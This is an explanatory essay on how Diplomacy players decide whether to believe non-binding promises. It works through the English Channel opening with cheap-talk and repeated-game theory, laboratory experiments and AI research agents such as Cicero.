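# Building trust in Diplomacy, where promises are not binding and moves are simultaneous

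## How a turn of Diplomacy works

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. It has no dice or cards. Players spend most of a session talking, usually privately in pairs, about what each of them will do next. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and the players reveal them all at once. The rules don't require players to do what they said they would.

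*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win. That combination has attracted AI researchers since the 1980s. To play well, a human or machine has to win the trust of people who have good reason to withhold it.

### The board and the orders

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, and players go by the names of their powers. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, which leaves twelve neutral.

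Each centre maintains one unit, either an army or a fleet, so a player who gains a centre may build a unit and a player who loses one must usually remove a unit. Each game year has two movement turns, spring and fall. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official rulebook, a centre changes hands only when a foreign unit is in it at the end of a fall turn. If a unit enters another player's centre in spring, the owner therefore has the fall turn to respond before losing it.

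Each turn, a unit can hold (stay and defend its region), move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit by adding its strength to that unit's move or defence. The supported unit may belong to another player. A fleet at sea can instead convoy an army from one coast to another.

All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a region. Most of the game's diplomacy follows from these two rules. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) illustrates this with an example. France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy. If the German army in Munich stays where it is, the French army enters. If Germany also orders its army to Burgundy, the two are equally strong and neither enters, which players call a bounce. If the French army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy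 attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support and the armies bounce again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep the supported French army out of Burgundy.

A lone attacker also cannot push out a unit that stays where it is, because the two are equally strong. A player with three or four units and several neighbours rarely has two to spare for one front unless another player lends support or a neighbour agrees to leave a different front alone. Many of the promises players make are therefore just to stay away.

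Support between players also requires some honesty, because a support order for a move has to match the move exactly. If an Austrian army in Bohemia supports a German army's move from Munich to Silesia, and the German army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support has no effect. So a player who wants help must reveal at least one real order in advance to someone who could use the information against them. Players can also give support without asking, and the recipient cannot refuse it even when it is unwelcome. In one of the rulebook's cases, Austria orders two armies into Budapest so that they block each other and keep the region empty, but Russia supports one of them and that army moves in.

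### Promises first, then orders

The rulebook allows thirty minutes of negotiation before the first turn and fifteen before each later one. Tournament players get less time. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for the 2025 world championship, allow fifteen minutes a turn in the first three game years and ten from 1908 onward, followed by two minutes of silence for writing orders.

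During the talks, players may say whatever they like. They bargain, plan joint attacks, spread rumours and make threats. They may also put agreements in writing, but written agreements are no more binding than spoken ones. A non-binding promise is a statement about one's future orders that no rule enforces. Anthony and colleagues call this sort of negotiation cheap talk, the game theorists' term for communication that does not itself change anyone's payoffs.

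Unlike a promise, a legal order is binding once a player has handed it in, even if the player wrote it by mistake. Everyone reveals their orders at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see what a partner does before choosing. A player can tell a partner "I will stay out if you stay out" but cannot write that condition into an order. Gray and colleagues class Diplomacy as a game of imperfect information because players move simultaneously, although they can always see the whole board. They add that the best play may involve some randomness, since an opponent who can predict an order can exploit it.

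A lie can do damage without an attack. In an example from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave. Germany believes this and orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army holds, so the German army cannot enter Prussia and stays in Berlin. This keeps the fleet in Kiel, and Germany has wasted the turn for both units.

### The English Channel in spring 1901

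On the first turn, England has a fleet in London and France has one in Brest. Both ports are supply centres, and the English Channel lies between them. A fleet in the Channel can move to either port, as well as to Wales, Belgium, Picardy and three neighbouring seas, so neither player wants the other's fleet there. Suppose England and France talk in private, each promises to leave the Channel empty, and they then write their orders.

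For the promise, all that matters is whether each player tries to enter the Channel. No other fleet starts next to it, so neither player can get support for the move. If both fleets try to enter, they bounce, so there are four possible outcomes.

If both keep their word, the Channel stays empty and the two fleets are free to move elsewhere. The rulebook's sample game opens this way, with the English fleet moving to the North Sea and the French fleet to Picardy. In the fall, the English fleet convoys an army to Norway and the French fleet tries to enter Belgium. Each player has left a home port unguarded to make these moves.

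If France makes the same move to Picardy but England breaks the promise, an English fleet sits in the Channel, next to an empty Brest. France has lost nothing yet, because it is only spring. In the fall, the English fleet can enter Brest and will capture the port if it is there when the turn ends. France can order its own fleet back from Picardy to force a bounce, which would leave Brest vacant but still French. That fleet then cannot go to Belgium. France also has to guess whether England means to attack Brest or wants the Channel for another purpose, such as reaching Belgium.

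If France breaks the promise instead, England faces a similar problem. A French fleet is next to London while the English fleet is in the North Sea. England must either bring a unit home to cover London or gamble that the French fleet is heading elsewhere. If the English fleet returns to London, it cannot convoy an army to Norway.

If both players break their agreement to leave the English Channel empty, their fleets bounce and remain in London and Brest. The Channel stays empty and neither player gains or loses a position, but each has wasted a fleet's turn and heard the other's order read out at the table.

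Players sometimes arrange a bounce on purpose. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its system with an exchange in which England proposes a bounce in the Channel and France declines, because it needs the fleet in the Mid-Atlantic against Italy. An arranged bounce requires very little trust, because each player's own order keeps the other out whatever the other does, but it leaves both fleets idle for a turn. If the players instead promise to stay out, both fleets are free to do something else, but each player relies on the other's order for protection. Whether either player has a reason to go in depends on how much they value each of the four combinations of going in and staying out.

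### What players learn afterwards, and what stays hidden

Everyone hears all the orders, which players at the championship read aloud, power by power. England and the five other players therefore know within minutes whether France kept out of the Channel.

The other five players don't know what England and France said to each other. Germany hears that both fleets ordered a move to the Channel, but it can't tell whether both players broke their promises or carried out an arrangement, because the orders are the same in either case. Germany can ask, but it must then rely on what England and France choose to report, and either may have a reason to favor a particular version. Other players can judge a player's record of keeping promises only to the extent that they know what the promises were.

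Players can't see each other's intentions, even when they are partners. Suppose France sends its fleet into the Channel despite its promise. It may have been lying from the start, or it may have meant the promise and then changed its plans after hearing something from Germany. Bakhtin and colleagues list both dishonesty and a change of mind among the things a player must allow for. France may also have gone in only because it feared that England would, or it may have written the wrong order. The order is the same in every case, though England would presumably want to treat France differently next turn depending on the reason.

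The Channel promise is also unusually specific, since it concerns one region and one turn. Players also make vaguer promises, such as general goodwill or help in some later year, and there may be no single moment when anyone can check whether those were kept.

### How games end and how players score

A game ends as soon as a player reaches 18 centres. Otherwise, the surviving players can agree to a draw, or play stops at a game year or clock time set beforehand. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a dataset of 156,468 games between humans, 39.9% ended in an outright win and 60.1% in a draw. Draws are common partly because players tend to combine against whoever is ahead.

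The rules for ending a game vary by event. In the experiments of Bakhtin and colleagues, play stopped at the end of 1908, which allows at most sixteen movement turns. At the 2025 championship, a draw needed a unanimous vote, the first three votes on each board were secret, and only the tournament directors knew when the final round would end.

When nobody wins outright, a scoring system divides the credit. Much of the AI research uses sum-of-squares scoring. Write C_i for the number of centres that player i holds at the end. The player's share is then

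score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

If a game stops with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares of their centre counts add up to 238. The leader therefore gets 100/238, or 42.0%, the runner-up gets 64/238, or 26.9%, and the player on two centres gets 1.7%. The average is always one seventh, about 14.3%. An outright winner gets the full 100%.

Because the scoring squares centre counts, a leader gains more by taking a centre from a strong player than from a weak one. If the leader in that game takes one centre from the runner-up just before the end, the leader's share rises from 42.0% to 49.6% and the runner-up's falls to 20.1%. Taking a centre from the two-centre player instead would raise the leader's share only to 47.3%. A strong neighbour who has left a centre unguarded because of a promise is therefore a more tempting target than a weak one.

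Under draw-size scoring, which Gray and colleagues name as the other common method, all survivors share equally, so the same late capture from the runner-up would gain the leader nothing. The championship system gives an outright winner 400 points. Otherwise, it gives each player ten points per centre, splits 60 points among the survivors, and gives a sole leader a bonus of twice their number of centres. With six survivors, a leader on 10 centres would score 130, and 142 after the capture. How much a player gains by breaking a promise depends on the scoring as well as the map, so results from one set of rules may not carry over to another.

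### Versions with and without talk

Players call their messages "press". The standard game has private press, as described above. In public press, everyone reads every message. In no-press, also known as gunboat, players send no messages. In all three, players give their orders in secret and reveal them together. Of the standard-map games that Paquette and colleagues collected, 105,266 had private messages (which the dataset leaves out), 33,279 were no-press and 1,290 were public press.

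In no-press games, players cannot send messages, but they still signal through their orders. They offer an alliance by supporting another player's unit unasked, or declare hostility by where they place their own units, and some propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Many of the better-known AI agents played only no-press games, because this avoids the problem of language. A no-press agent still has to predict what the other players will do, but it doesn't have to decide whether to believe their messages or how to get its own believed.

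Bakhtin and colleagues built their agent, Cicero, for the version with private talk. The difficulty, as they describe it, is that other players may not keep their word and may doubt the agent's. France has to judge whether the English fleet will stay out of the Channel and whether England believes that the French fleet will. England's belief matters even if France intends to keep its promise, because France has no order it can show England beforehand to prove it. If England expects a French fleet in the Channel, it has a reason to send its own fleet there to block it. France, having kept its word, then finds an English fleet next to Brest.

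## When a promise is worth believing in a single turn

France's choice about the Channel depends on how much it would gain by going in and how likely it thinks England is to stay out. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both stay out and 1 if both try to go in and bounce. If only one goes in, that player gets t points (t for temptation) and the other gets 0. Each cell of the table gives England's points first.

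| | France stays out | France goes in |
|---|---|---|
| **England stays out** | 3, 3 | 0, t |
| **England goes in** | t, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative and fit a case where both players want their fleets free to go elsewhere. The variable t stands for whatever makes betrayal more or less attractive on a given turn.

### How much trust staying out takes

Let p be the probability, in France's judgement, that England stays out. If France stays out too, it gets 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it expects 3p. If France goes in, it gets t when England stays out and 1 when England doesn't, so it expects tp + (1 − p). For any t below 4, staying out is at least as good when

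3p ≥ tp + (1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1/(4 − t).

With t = 2 the threshold is one half, so France should stay out if it thinks England is at least as likely to stay out as to go in. With t = 2.5 the threshold rises to two thirds. A French player who thinks there is a 60% chance that England stays out will therefore stay out when t = 2 (1.8 points against 1.6 for going in) but go in when t = 2.5 (1.9 points against 1.8 for staying out). At t = 3 France would have to be certain that England will stay out, and above 3 even certainty isn't enough. With t = 4, going in is worth 3p + 1, one point more than staying out whatever p is.

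In spring 1901 the temptation t is probably modest, because the owner of a threatened port still has the fall turn to defend it. It is higher in a fall turn when the port is already empty, and higher still just before the end of a game under sum-of-squares scoring. The two players may also have different values of t. England's threshold depends on its own temptation, but to predict France's move it has to guess France's. Two players who would both be content to leave the Channel empty can still fight over it if each overestimates the other's temptation.

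### If France could see England's order first

Suppose the rules let France read England's order before writing its own. With t = 2, France does best to copy England. If England has stayed out, France gets 3 by staying out and 2 by going in. If England has gone in, France gets 1 by going in and 0 by staying out. England can work this out, so it stays out and both players get 3. They don't need promises, because France can see England's order and England only has to be right about France's preferences. The same holds with t = 2.5. With t = 4, France goes in whatever it sees, so England goes in too and they get 1 each.

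When the order is hidden again, France and England must each guess what the other will do. With t = 2, it is still best to stay out if the other player stays out, and to go in if the other goes in. Both staying out and bouncing in the Channel are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own order. The two may bounce only because each feared the other would attack.

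Below t = 3, the difficulty comes from not knowing the other player's order, so talk might help by aligning the players' expectations. Above t = 3, a player wants to go in even if the other is sure to stay out, and better information about the other's order would not change that.

### Two tests for a promise

Cheap talk can affect players' payoffs because listeners act on what they hear. But there is always what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which everyone treats talk as noise. If France ignores England's messages, England has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, France is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept that this equilibrium always exists but find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the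 speaker would want them to believe it.

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for statements about what the speaker is going to do. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what they said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In their example, two colleagues who want to eat together are leaving the same garage in separate cars, and one names a restaurant. Her statement passes both tests because she will want to go there if her colleague believes her, and she has no reason to name it if she is going somewhere else, so her colleague can drive there.

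England's promise to stay out of the Channel is self-committing when t is below 3. If France believes it and stays out, England gets 3 by keeping its word and t by breaking it. When t is above 3, the promise is no longer self-committing, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot get selfish players to cooperate there, since a promise has to be at least self-committing to be credible.

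The self-signalling test is harder to pass. An English player who plans to enter the Channel gets t if France stays out and 1 if France enters too. That player would want France to doubt the promise only if t were below 1, meaning England preferred a bounce to having the Channel to itself. That is unlikely for a player sending a fleet there, so for any realistic t, England wants to be believed whether or not it is telling the truth.

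### Aumann's objection, and the replies

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise can tell the listener nothing. Take the Channel with t = 2. If England means to stay out, it gets 3 when France believes its promise and 0 when France goes in. If England means to go in, it gets 2 when France believes its promise and 1 when France goes in. England does better if believed in both cases, so it will promise to stay out whatever it intends. France therefore learns nothing from the promise, and if it already thought England would probably go in, it should still think so.

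An agreement doesn't help, because France's promise is open to the same objection. Aumann claims that an agreement gives no information about what the players will do, even if it is on the outcome both like best and neither would want to deviate if sure the other would keep to it.

How much this matters depends on the assumption that every player who means to go in will lie. Suppose players who mean to stay out always promise to, and players who mean to go in make the same promise with probability m. By Bayes' rule, a French player who started with belief p and then hears the promise should move to

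p / (p + (1 − p)m).

When m = 1, this equals p, which is Aumann's result. But if p is 40% and only half of the would-be attackers are willing to lie, the promise raises France's belief to 57%, which is enough for France to stay out when t = 2 but not when t = 2.5. A promise can carry information if some people dislike lying, even if many others don't.

A dislike of lying also changes what the speaker does. If discomfort at breaking a promise takes c points off a player's payoff, that player's threshold for keeping it falls to (1 − c)/(4 − t). With t = 2.5, setting c to 0.25 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. With t = 4, any c above 1 makes staying out better whatever the other player does. (Punishment in later turns can have a similar effect.) Farrell and Rabin note that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments with moderate stakes often behave as if they had feelings of this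 sort, cooperating when they expect the other player to.

Farrell replied in a 1988 article that timing matters. He finds Aumann's criticism compelling if England chooses its order before thinking about what to tell France, but thinks the matter is unclear if England speaks before choosing. If England has made the promise and thinks France believed it, England's best order is to stay out. If France can follow this reasoning, it has grounds for believing the promise. The reasoning is circular but consistent, as is Aumann's, in which France doubts the promise and England, expecting to be doubted, goes in. Farrell and Rabin say they see the force of the objection but suspect that talk would still do much to bring the players together. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory, so we have to look at how people behave.

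### A test in the laboratory

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with 252 people, mostly students, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They played in pairs, ten times each, and never learned who their partners were. Each player made either a safe choice or a cooperative one. If both cooperated, they earned 90 pesetas each, and if both played safe, they earned 70 each. If only one cooperated, the player who played safe earned 80 and the cooperator earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version.

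Since 80 is more than 70, a player who intends to play safe still wants the partner to cooperate, as Aumann's argument requires. In the three versions, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates with probability at least 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8 respectively. (Charness prints 5/6 for the second, but the payoffs give 6/7.) The first has the same threshold as the Channel with t = 2.5. The third has the payoffs of Aumann's own example and corresponds to t of about 2.86.

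In the main treatment, one player in each pair marked their intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Charness also ran the game without messages. In another treatment, the sender committed to a choice before writing the message, and both players knew this. A further treatment used prisoner's dilemma payoffs, where a player who defected alone got 120 and the partner got 10.

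| Treatment | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Receivers who cooperated after a promise | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, then choice | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| No message | – | – | – | 16% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

Promises made before the choice clearly carried information. Senders kept 94% of them, above even the 7/8 threshold, so receivers who believed them were right to. The cooperation rate barely differed between the three versions. Without messages, only 35% of choices were cooperative, and cooperation declined as the session went on.

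The results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had already made their choice, only 57% of promises were true, well below the 6/7 (about 86%) that this treatment required. Charness matched players within groups of six, and the results varied widely between groups. Two groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still mixed at the end. With only six groups, the most cautious statistical test cannot distinguish this treatment from having no messages.

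The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that a written promise alone doesn't make people keep their word. Of 71 senders who promised to cooperate, seven cooperated. Participants were willing to lie when lying left them better off whatever their partner did, and receivers expected them to lie.

England and France are in a somewhat different position because both make promises. Charness describes an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players announced their intentions in a game with Aumann's structure. Even when both had announced cooperation, only 50% of choices were cooperative. The figure was 96% in another game, where a player who meant to play safe had no reason to care what the partner did. Cooperating in that second game required somewhat less trust in the partner (80% against 87.5%), but the gap is still wide and suggests that self-serving promises do lose credibility,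 as Aumann predicted. Charness then tried the first game's payoffs with one-way written messages in Barcelona, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. The number of speakers, the written form or the participants may explain the difference, and Charness doesn't claim to know which.

For a Diplomacy player, the results support believing a promise when keeping it is also in the speaker's interest, and being much more careful when it isn't. They also give a reason to consider when the other player decided what to do. Diplomacy players write their orders after talking, as in the main treatment, but France may have planned its whole spring turn before speaking to England, and England can't check. The players in Barcelona did know whether the decision came before or after the talk. They also knew each other's payoffs exactly, and a mistake cost them well under a dollar.

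### Promises between outright opponents

England and France can both gain from peace in the English Channel because the other five players lose by it. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can make both better off. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains why talk about intentions conveys nothing in equilibrium in such a game. If the receiver could learn something useful from a message, they would use it to do better, and the sender would do worse. The sender would therefore prefer to send messages with no information, and the receiver should ignore them.

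His main example is a much simplified version of the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies attack either Calais or Normandy, and the Germans defend one of the two. Suppose the Allies gain 2 points for attacking Calais undefended, 1 point for attacking Normandy undefended, and nothing for attacking a defended target, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais one time in three, the Germans defend it two times in three, and the Allies average 2/3 of a point.

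Now suppose the Allies announce a target, and the announcements are partly truthful. Half the time they say "Calais", and then they attack Calais one time in two. The other half they say "Normandy", and then they attack Calais only one time in six. Overall they still attack Calais one time in three. But the Germans can now defend Calais when they hear "Calais" and Normandy when they hear "Normandy", which lowers the Allied average to 0.42, from the 0.67 the Allies would get by saying nothing.

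Diplomacy is much like this, since under sum-of-squares scoring the seven shares always add up to 100%, but two players can still gain together. In the earlier scoring example, where the leader had 10 centres, suppose the players with 6 and 5 centres agree to attack the leader and capture one centre each. The first player's share rises from 15.1% to 21.7% and the second's from 10.5% to 15.9%, while the leader's falls from 42.0% to 28.3%. Promises between the two can be worth believing because each benefits from the other's help.

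That common interest disappears if they are the last two players left. Allies can also lack it on a particular question. For example, if an English fleet in the Channel is bound for Brest, England wants France to think otherwise. England's assurance that it only wants Belgium therefore deserves much less belief than its spring promise to stay out of the Channel, though both are promises not to attack Brest.

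### How lies succeed

The zero-sum result implies that nobody should ever fall for an enemy's lie, but the Germans overdefended Calais after the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains this by dropping the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does.

In his model, some players follow simple rules that start from the literal meaning of a message. The most naive receiver believes the message, so a sender who expects to meet such a receiver lies. A receiver who expects that lie does the opposite of what a believer would do, and a sender who expects this reversal tells the truth. On this account, real people stop after one or two of these steps. Other players are sophisticated. They know roughly how common each kind of player is and choose their best response.

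If most players are sophisticated, messages don't affect the outcome, as in the standard theory. If few are, a sophisticated sender picks the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. A sophisticated receiver can then lose too, because he knows that some messages are lies but not what kind of sender sent this one. Crawford's model also offers an explanation for why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy, although the reverse would have won them more if it had worked. For plausible mixtures of players, he finds no sensible equilibrium in which sophisticated senders try for the larger gain.

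Experiments give some support to the idea that people start from a message's literal meaning. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and sent a report of it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender wanted a choice 0, 1 or 2 higher than the true number. With a gap of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which reports carry no information. Senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers believed them more than they should have. The reports were about a fact rather than a plan, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about promises.

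If Diplomacy players are similar, honest senders make promises informative on average, as in the calculation with m above. But credulous receivers make lying profitable, which leads more players to lie and makes the average promise less reliable. How much to believe a promise therefore depends on who tends to play as well as on the payoffs.

### Agreements that need little trust

Players can also choose agreements that depend less on belief, such as an arranged bounce in the Channel. If England keeps the agreement and France breaks it by staying away, England takes the Channel and gets t, which at t = 2 is better than the 1 point it expected, while France gets 0. A broken promise by France never leaves England worse off, so there is no trust threshold to meet. However, each player gets two points less from a bounce than if both stayed out of the Channel.

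Norman writes in *The English Channel* that this bounce was once the standard opening for the two powers. His article draws on a veteran player's recollection, not a count of games. The bounce meant that neither player had to cover their home centres in the fall. But France usually gained only one centre in 1901 instead of two. With its fleet still in Brest, it could capture both Spain and Portugal that year only by sending both armies south, which left Burgundy open to Germany.

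France therefore began to ask England to leave the Channel empty, and offered in return to support an English move into Belgium in the fall. The French fleet could then go to the Mid-Atlantic and on towards Spain and Portugal, and each player gained a centre that year. France still had to deal with Germany over Burgundy, but it could support its own army in or arrange a bounce there, so it had to trust only England.

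Norman complains that the agreement has since become so routine that England asks for nothing in return and the support into Belgium rarely comes. An English player who requests a bounce now risks offending France for several turns, because the request can look like an accusation.

Talking is still useful even when the orders would protect both sides without it. Turkey faces a similar choice on the first turn, when its fleet can enter the Black Sea or leave it to Russia. In an article reprinted in *Selected Articles*, a collection from the players' magazine Diplomacy World, John Torrey describes a Turkish player who doesn't want to commit to attacking Russia but doesn't trust Russia enough to send the fleet to Constantinople instead. An arranged bounce in the Black Sea, which Norman says is common, means Turkey doesn't have to do either. Turkey gives its fleet the same order as it would in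 an attack, but because the players have discussed it, Russia has less reason to take it as one.

A promise of support exposes the player who relies on it. Suppose a German unit is defending Belgium and England attacks with one unit, expecting French support. If the support comes, England takes Belgium, two to one. If France does something else with its army, the attack fails, England wastes a unit's turn, and Germany learns that England wants Belgium. France could do more damage by supporting the German unit, or by entering the Channel while the English fleet is busy elsewhere. England loses by keeping its side of the plan when France doesn't, the reverse of what happens in the arranged bounce.

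England's and France's statements about this attack also differ in credibility. France's promise of support isn't self-signalling, because France may want England to count on that support whether or not it intends to provide it. England's statement that it will attack Belgium is somewhat more credible, because French support is useless to England unless it attacks. But a hostile England might ask for support just to keep a French army occupied.

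The two halves of the exchange Norman describes also happen at different times. England leaves the Channel empty in spring, but the French support isn't due until fall. By then the French fleet is already in the Mid-Atlantic, and England has nothing left to withhold in that bargain if France decides to use its army for something else.

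## Repeated turns, third parties and the end of the game

France still has a reason to send the promised support into Belgium, because England will be its neighbour next year. If France breaks its word in the fall, England can order its fleet into the Channel in the spring and keep ordering it there in later turns. Whether this threat keeps France honest depends on how much France would gain by breaking its promise and how much it cares about later turns.

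### When later turns outweigh one betrayal

With the Channel payoffs and t = 4, a player has no reason to believe a promise about a single turn. Suppose the two players now face the same choice every turn, and both stay out until either one goes in, then go in on every turn after that. Let δ be the value this turn of a point next turn. It is below 1 mainly because the game may end before then, or the two powers may no longer have units near each other.

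If France keeps its promise, it gets 3 points every turn. If it breaks the promise, it gets 4 points now and 1 point on each later turn. It gains 1 point today and loses 2 points a turn from then on, so it should keep the promise when

1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Cooperation can therefore last if the next turn is worth at least a third as much as the present one. For any t above 3, this minimum fraction is (t − 3)/(t − 1), which is one half at t = 5 and three quarters at t = 9.

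England's threat is believable in one respect, because going in is its best order if France goes in too. But each hostile turn also leaves England 2 points worse off, and both players would do better to make peace. If France expects England to relent after one hostile turn, it stands to lose only 2δ, and the threshold rises to one half. With two hostile turns the threshold is 0.37, so a fairly short punishment deters France almost as well as a permanent one. Cooperation may never start, though. If each player always expects the other to go in, both go in forever, however much they value the future.

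### Stabs that prevent retaliation

The calculation assumes that the victim can punish as effectively after the breach as before it. In Diplomacy, losing a centre usually costs the victim a unit. Suppose England captures Brest and then gets w points in each hostile turn instead of 1. With t = 4, the threshold becomes 1/(4 − w), which is one half at w = 2 and two thirds at w = 2.5. At w = 3, England does as well each turn fighting a weakened France as it did cooperating before the breach, so it gains by attacking at any δ below 1.

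A player planning a stab (an attack on someone who expected cooperation) therefore has good reason to wait until they can take enough to make the victim harmless. Eliminating the victim prevents them from retaliating, and winning outright ends the game before anyone can. A leader who could reach the winning total of 18 centres this fall is playing something close to a one-turn game with each neighbour, so even a long record of kept promises is weak evidence of what the leader will do.

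The temptation also changes from turn to turn. With δ = 1/2, future cooperation is worth 2 points today, enough to deter an attack when t is at most 5. Suppose both players can see that England will have an opening in the fall with t = 6. England will take it, so the peace will end whatever France does in the spring. France therefore loses nothing by attacking first if its own t is already above 3. France could avoid this by keeping a unit near Brest, which would make the fall attack less attractive and leave France better able to retaliate, but that unit could not then go to Spain or Belgium.

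### Reasoning back from a known last turn

A fixed final year creates a similar problem for the whole game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets out the standard argument. On the last turn there is no future to protect, so with t = 4 both players go in. On the turn before, they know they can't change what happens on the last turn, so they go in then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If England and France played the Channel game for sixteen turns, the most that a game ending in 1908 allows, by this logic they would get 16 points each instead of the 48 they could have had. A win or a draw might end the game sooner, but players can still reason back from the last possible turn.

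The argument holds only if t is above 3 on the last turn. If t is 2 by then, both staying out and bouncing are equilibria, so the players can plan to stay out on the last turn if nobody has cheated and to bounce otherwise. A player facing t = 4 on the second-last turn would then gain 1 point by cheating and lose 2 on the last. Under sum-of-squares scoring, though, temptation is usually greatest on the last turn.

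It also needs both players to know which turn is last, and to know that the other knows. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible. The world championship creates this kind of doubt by telling only the tournament directors when the final round will end.

### A small chance of an honest partner

In experiments, people who play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times often cooperate for a while and earn more than the theory predicts. Kreps and colleagues explain this by assuming that players are slightly unsure what kind of player they face. Suppose England thinks there is a small probability ε that France always plays tit-for-tat, staying out at first and then copying England's previous move. Otherwise France is an ordinary self-interested player.

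England can stay out until France first goes in, and then go in for the rest of the game. Against a tit-for-tat player, this earns 3 points a turn. Against an ordinary player, England at worst gets 0 instead of 1 on a single turn. With sixteen turns to play and ε at 10%, trusting France this way gains England 3.2 points on average over permanent hostility and risks at most 1.

An ordinary French player now has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player. If France goes in unprovoked, England learns that it is dealing with an ordinary opponent and, by the backward argument, they both bounce until the end. While enough turns remain, keeping up the pretence gains France more than the one extra point from going in. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of turns on which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game,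 the players therefore cooperate on all but a small fraction of turns.

A game of Diplomacy may not be long enough for the proof to apply. With the Channel payoffs at t = 4, the formula from Kreps and colleagues guarantees that an ordinary France behaves like a tit-for-tat player only while more than 2 + 5/ε turns remain. At ε = 10% that is 52 turns, and ε has to be above about 36% for the guarantee to cover even the first of sixteen turns. But they warn that their bounds are loose. In one of their examples the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, and the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it appears to predict behaviour well.

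The peace can last even if England is not deceived. Suppose England knows that France is an ordinary player, but France isn't sure that England knows. France keeps up the act in the hope of fooling England, and England pretends to be fooled because it benefits from the peace. Kreps and colleagues show that this can also happen with further layers of uncertainty, such as when France knows that England sees through the act but isn't sure whether England knows that France knows. Cooperation until near the end remains rational unless the truth about France is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

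They also try a different kind of doubt, in which each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to betrayal. In the Channel, this means a small chance that the other player's t is below 3. Cooperation until the last few turns is then possible, but only if both players have this doubt, and permanent hostility is possible too. The tit-for-tat version gives a firmer result because it assumes a player who will return cooperation even against its own interest.

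### Credibility built up to be spent

If self-interested players imitate honest ones, good behaviour may be preparation for a betrayal. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a player who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other player benefits from building a reputation for reliability and, under some conditions, from later exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, note that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

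In an example adapted from Kreps and Wilson, a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth half a point to the board each time. A second candidate is worth 1 point if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he sincerely shares its preference. Otherwise he is an opportunist, who gets 3 points for following his own policy in the post, 2 for following the board's, and 1 for following his own policy out of the post. If there were only one appointment, the board would choose the safe candidate.

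With five, the board appoints the second candidate at least the first four times. An opportunist follows the board's policy for three periods, does so with probability one half in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth. If he behaves well in the fourth period, the board's belief that he is sincere rises to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2,

which makes it indifferent between the two candidates for the last appointment.

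The board learns nothing from the three good periods at the start, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way, so it still believes that he is sincere with probability one third. It benefits anyway, since a well-behaved opportunist is worth twice as much as the safe candidate. England can likewise benefit for years from a French ally that intends to attack eventually, provided England notices when the incentives change. France's conduct is informative only when an opportunist might have acted differently, for example when France passes up a capture it could have made safely.

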